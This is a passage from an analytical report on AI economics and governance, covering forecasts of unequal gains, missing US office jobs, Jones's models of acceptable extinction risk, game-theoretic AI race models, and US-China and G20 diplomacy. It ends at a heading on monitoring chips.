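The experts at the 2019 summit also worried that the gap between economies with and without AI would widen. *The Global Impact of AI* (Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, International Monetary Fund, 2025) supports this concern, estimating that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Rich countries have more office work for AI to assist, and better access to chips and data. Better preparation in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

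In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme warned that AI could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries, because many of them lack reliable electricity, internet access and skills. The agency wanted to prevent this divergence. The White House economists, who chose almost the same title a month later, hoped the United States would come out ahead in it.

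Both are forecasts. A poor country could gain a great deal and still fall further behind. A village that gets its first decent medical advice from a phone is better off even if a hospital in Boston gains more. The gap matters more when weighing benefits against existential risk, because the village would face the same chance of extinction as Boston for a smaller gain.

### Missing office jobs

Within rich countries, the best-known recent figure on who might lose out is about American office workers. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and compared that with the actual 31.9 million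 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

According to the researchers, employers never hired most of the "missing" workers. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the rest of the shortfall is growth that did not happen. Employers elsewhere in the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

The figure depends on the assumption that office employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could replace very little office work, so any early part of the fall probably had causes other than AI.

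Their evidence on beginners is a bit better, because it compares industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. Rivera (2026), in *El mercado laboral de Estados Unidos invierte la ecuación*, reports another Burning Glass analysis that fits this pattern. Young Americans without a degree had their lowest unemployment rate since before the 2008 financial crisis, while young graduates were having an unusually hard time. Still, the industries that use AI most may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

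In the newest figures, by contrast, professional and business services added about 70,000 of the 165,000 new American jobs in October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). A recruiter told Marketplace that companies that had hoped to replace people with AI increasingly wanted people who could work with it. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that job openings in finance and professional services also rose that month, and that layoffs stayed near historic lows.

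One good month doesn't rule out a shortfall that built up over years. At 70,000 jobs a month, adding 1.5 million would take about 21 months, and not every job in professional and business services is an office job. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that standard statistics can miss jobs that new technologies create, which would make losses easier to see than gains.

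Forecasters disagree about which workers will suffer. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation in the next decade. They expect over 70% of the declining employment to be in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, such as clerical work, sales and driving. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, expects AI's effect to fall almost entirely on well-paid white-collar sectors. The forecasts differ somewhat in scope, since McKinsey's also includes other automation and wider economic trends. But a government that planned retraining for the wrong group would waste a lot of money, and McKinsey thinks only about one in seven displaced workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

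AI may well have reduced hiring of young office workers, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

### Jones's rule for when to stop

Charles Jones, the economist who expects weak links to slow growth, has also worked out how much extinction risk AI's benefits would justify if they were enormous. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises economic growth to a rate g but carries a chance d of killing everyone for each year that people use it. After T years, consumption per person is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT).

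One more year of AI makes every later year richer by a fraction g of a year's consumption. It also brings a chance d of losing all those later years. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the expected loss is d × v. People should therefore go on using the AI while d × v is less than g, and stop when

v = g/d.

Population size and the weight given to the future cancel out, because the gain and the loss affect the same people over the same years.

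American officials value a life at around $10 million, which is $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption (v). Jones sets growth with AI (g) at 10% and existential risk (d) at 1%, though he says his risk figures are "completely made up". With these numbers g/d is 10, so people should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

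The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because life gets better while each extra dollar matters less. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra dollars lose their value, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Consumption when people should stop | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
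| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, where today's consumption counts as 1. For v to reach 10, the logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. With risk aversion of 2, v equals 7 times consumption, minus 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes about four and a half years at the same growth rate.

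If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/d falls to 5. Because this is below 6, people should not use the AI at all, whatever their risk aversion. Under logarithmic utility, the extra percentage point cuts the time they should use it from 40 years to zero. No survey of experts is precise enough to tell the two risks apart.

### Why the answers differ so much

The two versions differ in how much extreme wealth improves well-being. This table shows the well-being from a year of life in the model's units, where being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today counts as 6.

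| Consumption | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7.0 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so the total has no upper limit. If risk aversion is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the total can never exceed 7. Someone who already has six sevenths of that maximum would be foolish to risk losing it for the remaining seventh unless the chance of loss was small.

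Jones finds the logarithmic version unappealing because it implies that any risk short of certain death would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Many economists also use values above 1 for relative risk aversion. The cautious answer therefore seems better supported, although it is hard to measure how people would value 55 times an average American's consumption, since the few billionaires who could consume that much are not a representative sample.

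### Longer lives

The acceptable level of risk changes if AI also helps people live longer. In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving an average life of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve, raising the average life to 200 years. The table shows the largest one-off chance of extinction worth taking.

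| Risk aversion | Lifespans stay the same | Lifespans double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Unlike a second car, a second century of life can be worth as much as the first. Jones says that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since one adds years of life and the other takes them away. In his simplest example, the same number of people are born each year and future years count as much as present ones. If lives double in length, the total years lived also double, so even a 50% chance of extinction leaves the expected total unchanged.

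The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a benefit far beyond anything AI has achieved in medicine. The Swedish trial found more tumours but did not come close to halving the death rate. Narrow medical tools like the one in that trial might also lengthen lives without anyone building a system that poses an existential risk. If so, only the extra years of life that depend on the dangerous system should count in its favour.

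Jones also leaves out the option of delay. He compares having AI now with never having it, but people could first spend ten years making it safer. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. A blog post that extends 'The AI Dilemma' covers such pauses, and according to its corrected code, some pause is best in some of the cases.

### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu, who made the low estimate of AI's productivity gains, also co-wrote a paper with a different model, which focuses on delay. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) considers a new technology that grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but may turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after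 finding that they harmed learning.

Society doesn't know at first whether the technology will cause a disaster, but becomes more confident that it won't with every year that passes without one. In the worked example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. It therefore makes sense to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add the others later.

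In this example, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't reverse the decision, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces with it. The best plan then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and waiting a few years gives up only a small part of the benefits when most of them lie in a rich future.

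Companies would adopt AI too soon, because they keep the profits but bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use according to the harm it could cause in each sector, or banning it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

In the model, a disaster is not extinction, since the economy continues afterwards. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. But twenty years of weak AI without a disaster might reveal little about a much stronger system, in which case the falling estimate of the probability of disaster would be falsely reassuring. The model makes a good case for caution about irreversible steps, but its figure of 40 to 60 years is not a reliable timetable.

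### The case for going faster

All these models treat the world without AI as safe or nearly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that the world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses. Those dangers would remain if technology stopped advancing today, and even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough time.

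If humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology before better defences make it safe, faster progress could lower the total risk of extinction by shortening that stage. At a risk of 1% a year, a 50-year stage carries a total risk of about 39%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to 25 years and lowers the total risk to about 22%. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk could therefore rise at first and later fall, as air pollution has done in many countries that industrialised.

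Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth does not reduce the chance of survival.

This works for dangers that come from living with a technology, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, but less well for dangers that come from creating something new. In their slides for a 2025 economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI whose effect is immediate and unknown. If switching on each new system carries a fixed risk, going faster doesn't directly change the total risk, because people take the same gambles sooner. If running several such experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one at a time, going faster can add to the risk.

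The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, including the protective ones, or that policy responds sensibly. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls to zero. This looks much like the pacing problem. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks stopping all technology would be safe, but a weak reason to speed up AI in particular, since many worries about AI concern untested new systems and slow institutions.

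### How much to spend on safety

A government that doesn't want to stop AI could still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person.

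In the model's main example, AI carries a one-off 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's output on safety would halve the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, a total of 1.58 years of output, which lowers the overall risk from 1% to 0.67%.

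Nobody knows how much a given sum would improve safety, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If safety work is only a fifth as effective as in the main example, the best amount falls from 15.8% to zero. The average therefore reflects the values Jones chose at least as much as anything known about AI safety, and a government would do better to start with a smaller sum and find out what it achieves.

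These figures count only people alive today. Giving some weight to future people, but assuming there are only as many of them as there are people now, raises the main result to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think governments should leave such arguments aside, because taking the interests of all future generations seriously would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and a democracy can't base its policy on that. They argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments already use for things like road safety is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

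### Objections to the trade

Giving future generations more weight also causes problems in Jones's 2023 model, because it makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth but less cautious if AI also doubles lifespans. With risk aversion of 2 and an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once, the largest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and rises to 91% in the second. With so little discounting, the long-lived future is worth about eleven times as much as the ordinary one, so a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it is worth about as much as the ordinary future for certain.

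Few people would take that bet, and their reluctance is a reason to doubt the method. The model adds up years of life regardless of who lives them. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and the usual definition of an existential risk also distinguishes between them.

Consent is a separate problem. A patient may choose an operation with a 4% risk of death, but a surgeon may not perform it without the patient's consent, however good the odds. Jones's planner decides for everybody. A vote would be fairer, though children and people not yet born could not take part, and one country's voters would be risking the lives of people in every other country. Defenders of AI can reply that societies routinely impose risks without unanimous consent, by allowing cars for example,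 and that blocking a cure also condemns people who never agreed to it. That is true, but a road accident doesn't kill everyone, so voters can still change the rules afterwards.

The gains are also spread less evenly than the risk. In the model, everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year. If an average American's consumption grew by only 5%, with the same 1% risk, g/d would be 5, and that person should want no AI. Someone who lost their job and earned less as a result would face the same risk of extinction.

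Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk from AI, provided the gains reach them, because extra income benefits them more. With risk aversion of 2, a person with half the average American's consumption would want about 11 years of AI, while a person with twice the average would want none. But companies and governments in rich countries largely make the decisions, and IMF and UN forecasts suggest that most of the gains will stay there. Redistribution could bring more of the gains to poorer people. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three American presidents, to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, education and public services. That would help American workers, but a garment worker in Ethiopia would still bear the risk without receiving a share of the revenue.

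## Why states and companies find it hard to slow down together

A government can conclude that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and still not slow down, because a rival may keep developing AI and pull ahead. If its rivals reason the same way, they can all end up in a race that none of them wanted.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states are each trying to build a very powerful AI, and each can be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth 0, and a disaster takes D points from each state. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no disaster. If only one is fast, there is a 10% chance of disaster, and otherwise the fast state wins. If both are fast, the chances of winning are even again, but the risk of disaster rises to 20%.

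If D is 100, a disaster is as bad as winning is good. If only one state is fast, it can expect 90% of 100 points minus 10% of 100 points, which is 80. Its careful rival can't win but still shares in any disaster, so it expects −10. If both are fast, they avoid disaster 80% of the time and each then wins half the time, which gives each 40 − 20 = 20 points.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
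| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A −10, B 80 |
| A is fast | A 80, B −10 | A 20, B 20 |

Suppose two states each choose whether to develop AI quickly or carefully, and each gains 30 points more by moving quickly, whatever the other does. Both then move quickly and get 20 points each, though they could have had 50 each if both had been careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help by itself, because each state would gain by breaking it. A treaty would need a penalty of more than 30 points for breaking it, or more than 60 if only half of violations were detected.

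The result changes if a disaster is bad enough. Going fast always adds 40 points to what a state can expect from winning and 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so it benefits a state only while a tenth of D is less than 40. Once D exceeds 400, each state does better by being careful, even if the other is fast. With D at 500, for example, a state with a fast rival expects −50 points if it is careful and −60 if it is fast. Neither state then needs to trust or inspect the other, so a shared belief in the danger can matter as much as a treaty. But if one state thinks D is 500 and the other thinks it is 100, the first will be careful and the second will go fast.

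Human extinction would surely be a loss of more than 400 points, but states may still find it hard to slow down. Governments disagree about how likely a disaster is, and if the risks were 1% and 2% instead of 10% and 20%, the loss from a disaster, D, would have to exceed 4,900 points before care became the better choice. Governments may also see defeat itself as a disaster. At the original risks, if the loser of the race lost 100 points instead of none, the threshold would rise from 400 to 900. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. It also argues that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

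### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, which allows any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

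Each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others do. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose the same level, µ divided by enmity times the number of teams, or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. The formulas for the other cases, with the same µ and enmity, give these risks:

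| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

An AI race becomes more dangerous when there are more rivals and when teams know more about each other. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When everyone knows how capable each team is, a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead, while one with a large lead can be more careful.

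Extra teams reduce the risk, however, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning. Halving enmity cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

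This result covers only information about who is ahead, so it isn't a general argument against openness. The teams choose their safety level once, so the model can't show what happens when a state learns that its rival is being careful and responds in kind. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Publicly ranking AI systems could therefore make a race worse, while exchanging safety records could ease it.

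*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The players had only a simplified game at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a president would behave. But it suggests that a country that thinks it is losing may be the hardest to persuade to slow down.

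### Whether coming first matters so much

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the assumption behind all of this, that the winner gets nearly everything. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy over decades, and that inventing it first matters much less. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook Britain, partly because it trained many mechanical engineers and used machines in many industries. Japan later led in several kinds of electronics without overtaking the United States, which made wider use of computers.

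If Ding is right, second place is worth a lot. Suppose it is worth 70 points in the two-state game instead of 0, with everything else unchanged. Two careful states now expect 85 points each, while a state that goes fast against a careful rival expects only 80. Against a fast rival, a state expects 53 points if it is careful and 48 if it also goes fast. Care is now the better choice in both cases, as long as D is above 50. Changing what governments believe about the prize can therefore work as well as changing what they believe about the danger.

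Ding's examples are persuasive for AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology. They are less reassuring if AI can improve itself, because an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. No earlier technology offers a test of that. Military uses also differ from economic ones, because a country whose rival gets a decisive weapon first can't wait twenty years for the technology to spread. But governments would race unnecessarily if they acted on the expectation of an intelligence explosion that never came, which is the danger Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about in 2018.

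### What governments have agreed so far

Since 2023 governments have mostly agreed to keep talking.

| Attempt | Who takes part | What they promise | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits at Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) | Dozens of governments, with pledges from companies at Seoul | Joint study of risks, company safety plans, wider access to AI | Nothing in law |
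| UN scientific panel | 40 experts who serve as individuals | Yearly reports on the evidence | Nothing, and the panel may not prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Discussion of non-military AI | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Talks on risks and benefits, and a line for AI incidents | A political commitment to talk |
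| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen (November 2026) | The two leaders | Human involvement in major military action | A spoken understanding |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | The G20, if its members agree | Britain's four guardrails | Nothing yet |

The AI summits came closest to limiting development in Seoul, where 16 companies, including one from China, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below a threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, and no one can fine it for changing that threshold. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, though China and India signed it. The New Delhi summit put more emphasis on access and development.

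The United Nations has the widest membership. Its General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could still help with the first problem in the game, that states don't share a view of the danger, but it would help more if the United States, which has the most computing power, accepted it.

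Legally binding rules exist in a few places. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell in the EU market, and the Council of Europe has a treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty leaves out national security, and neither the Act nor the treaty limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

#### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China matter most for an AI race. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi Jinping's state visit in September. The seventh is an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

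The White House described the same arrangement but called the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) also found no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

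Some people have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline didn't limit either country's missiles, but it was still worth having. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation through the channel could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. However, the channel does nothing to reduce the incentive to develop AI quickly.

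Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Voice of America did not find this commitment in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or presses a button when the system recommends it.

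The rivalry continued through the same week, as the American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders he would oppose any "robust regulation" of AI. Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments can apparently agree on particular uses of AI that frighten them both, but they have not agreed to slow its development.

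#### Britain's plan for the G20

The Manchester Compact is named after the city that will host the G20 summit in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion before this December's G20 meeting in Miami, and it has offered other countries the institute's help with testing models. The offer of help may be more useful than the proposed standards because it does not depend on an international agreement.

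The G20 is a sensible place to seek an international agreement on AI because both the United States and China belong to it. But its members decide by consensus, and their declarations have no legal force. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, says that the plan needs the support of both countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That protects British companies from stricter rules than their rivals face. But it also means that Britain is waiting for other countries to take precautions first, and no country would take them if all did the same.

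A frightening accident might change that. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments moved quickly after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, adopting a convention five months later that requires countries to warn others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. In the game's terms, a crisis raises everyone's estimate of D at once. But relying on a crisis is a poor plan for existential risk, because the first large accident might leave nobody able to learn from it.

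### Companies and antitrust law

Companies face the same temptation as states, and American companies are also subject to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories publicly supported slowing AI down. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press (2026) also reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

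American antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to release fewer or weaker products is close to a standard example. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that an industry cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Regulators also have reason to suspect that companies discussing safety in private may agree to provide less of it. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of working together to delay devices that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled.

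The subscribers will still probably struggle if public statements are their only evidence. Courts want evidence of an agreement, and several executives can reach the same opinion separately. The law also generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules, even rules that would limit competition. An executive who says that Congress should slow the whole industry therefore faces much less legal risk than one who calls a rival to propose a joint pause.

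Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance has worked for a similar problem. In 2014 the antitrust authorities announced that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without fear of prosecution. They could give the same assurance about sharing information on dangerous model behaviour or failed safety tests. Guidance could hardly make a joint pause legal, though, because a pause limits what customers can buy.

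Even a full antitrust waiver would only permit companies to agree to slow down. Each would still gain by breaking the agreement, and Chinese developers would be outside it. Antitrust law is an obstacle to private deals, but it doesn't stop a government from slowing its own companies down. A law that applied the same limits to every company in the country would remove the antitrust risk and the incentive to break a private agreement, but not the foreign competition.

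### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier AI developer to slow down. They have a reason to support caution, because they would share in a global disaster without ever having a chance of winning the race. But many of them have more reason to worry that they won't get the technology at all.

The two-state game can include such a country, C. Suppose C values access to AI at 30 points and D is still 100. If the two leaders race and sell to everyone, C expects 80% of 30 points minus 20% of 100, or 4 points. If the leaders agree to be careful and keep the technology to themselves, C gets nothing, so it would narrowly prefer the dangerous race. If they are careful and also share, C gets 30. A slowdown that offers poorer countries no access therefore gives them little reason to support it, even if they believe the warnings.

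An AI agreement that fixed the present ranking of countries would meet the same complaint as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons, the others gave up the right to acquire them, and in return all were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but many governments still complain that the five have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) makes a related point about companies, arguing that people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but not use it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

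China has noticed this demand. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored its UN resolution on helping poorer countries build up their own AI. In Shenzhen, IANS reports, Xi offered $20 million for Asia-Pacific cooperation and new institutions in fields including digital technology and clean energy. The sum is far too small to give any country a frontier laboratory, but it offers them a chance to take part.

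Some middle powers have leverage over AI development through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that such middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and recommends that Britain help. Together, the three suppliers could make access to chips depend on safety rules that Washington and Beijing would not have written for themselves. They would first have to solve a smaller version of the same coordination problem, because each earns a great deal from selling to competitors in the AI race.

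## Monitoring AI projects across borders

An agreement to slow AI down is worth little if nobody can tell whether the other side is keeping it, and checking requires methods a distrustful rival would accept. Velarde called monitoring the hardest work, but she had in mind projects such as using AI to improve schools or clinics. Monitoring those mostly requires good statistics.

### Whether public-benefit projects work

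Suppose a charity gives some clinics an AI system that predicts which patients will miss appointments, so that staff can phone them. To find out whether it helps, someone has to measure attendance before the system arrives (a baseline) and compare the results with those at similar clinics that don't have it (a comparison group). They also have to keep measuring after the pilot ends and the charity's engineers have left.

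Wilder and Zhou (2025) explain in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that simple before-and-after figures can mislead. Suppose attendance was 60%, 64% and 68% in the three years before a charity introduced an AI system, and 70% in the year after. The charity could report a gain of 6 points over the earlier average of 64%. But attendance was already rising by 4 points a year and would have reached 72% on that trend, so the system may have made things slightly worse. The trend might also have levelled off without the system, which is why a comparison group is better than extrapolating from earlier years.

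The best comparison assigns the system at random, with enough people to detect a realistic effect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,500 patients in each group to detect a rise in attendance from 60% to 65%, and more if it assigns whole clinics rather than individual patients. A pilot with 100 patients can show that staff can use the system, but is too small to show that it works. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to state which kind of study they have done, publish their plans in advance and justify each choice of outcome. Health projects that aim to make people healthier sometimes count how often people respond to messages instead, because the software records that automatically.

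Many AI projects never reach the stage where monitoring would matter. According to *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), the number of AI projects for social impact grew from 170 in 2018 to more than 600 in 2023, but only a small fraction reach real use. *Come to us first* (2024) looked at 14 projects from the point of view of the community organisations involved, and only two had ended in real use. One organisation lost its technical support when the funding ran out after a year. The researchers mostly judged projects by model accuracy, which helped them publish papers but did not produce the other results the organisations wanted. Fourteen projects are too few for a reliable success rate, but this mismatch in aims is probably common.

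Outcome data were already scarce in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey of the field, recommended that projects report measures that matter to the system's users, then run field trials, then look for side effects. Many projects did not complete the first step, and almost none went further. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021), written by people who run such projects, describes their difficulties in measuring impact. Better studies have been done since, including the World Bank's trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, so the problem is not a lack of knowledge about how to measure outcomes.

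The main international organiser is the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, which has run the AI for Good summit since 2017. Velarde says the summit promotes projects that both pursue and monitor the UN's development goals. The ITU also compiles a list of UN agencies' AI projects. Because the agencies describe their own projects, the list is a useful catalogue but weak evidence of whether the projects work.

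Countries also differ in what they can measure. In 2021 the World Health Organization estimated that four in ten deaths worldwide go unregistered, and that in its African region only one in ten is recorded. A health ministry without death records can't easily tell whether an AI tool saves lives, even if it is willing to share its data. It would have to pay for a special survey, which could cost more than the tool. The benefits of these projects are therefore often hardest to show in the places that could gain the most. Money and trained staff would solve much of this problem without any new science.

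### Why treaty proposals count chips

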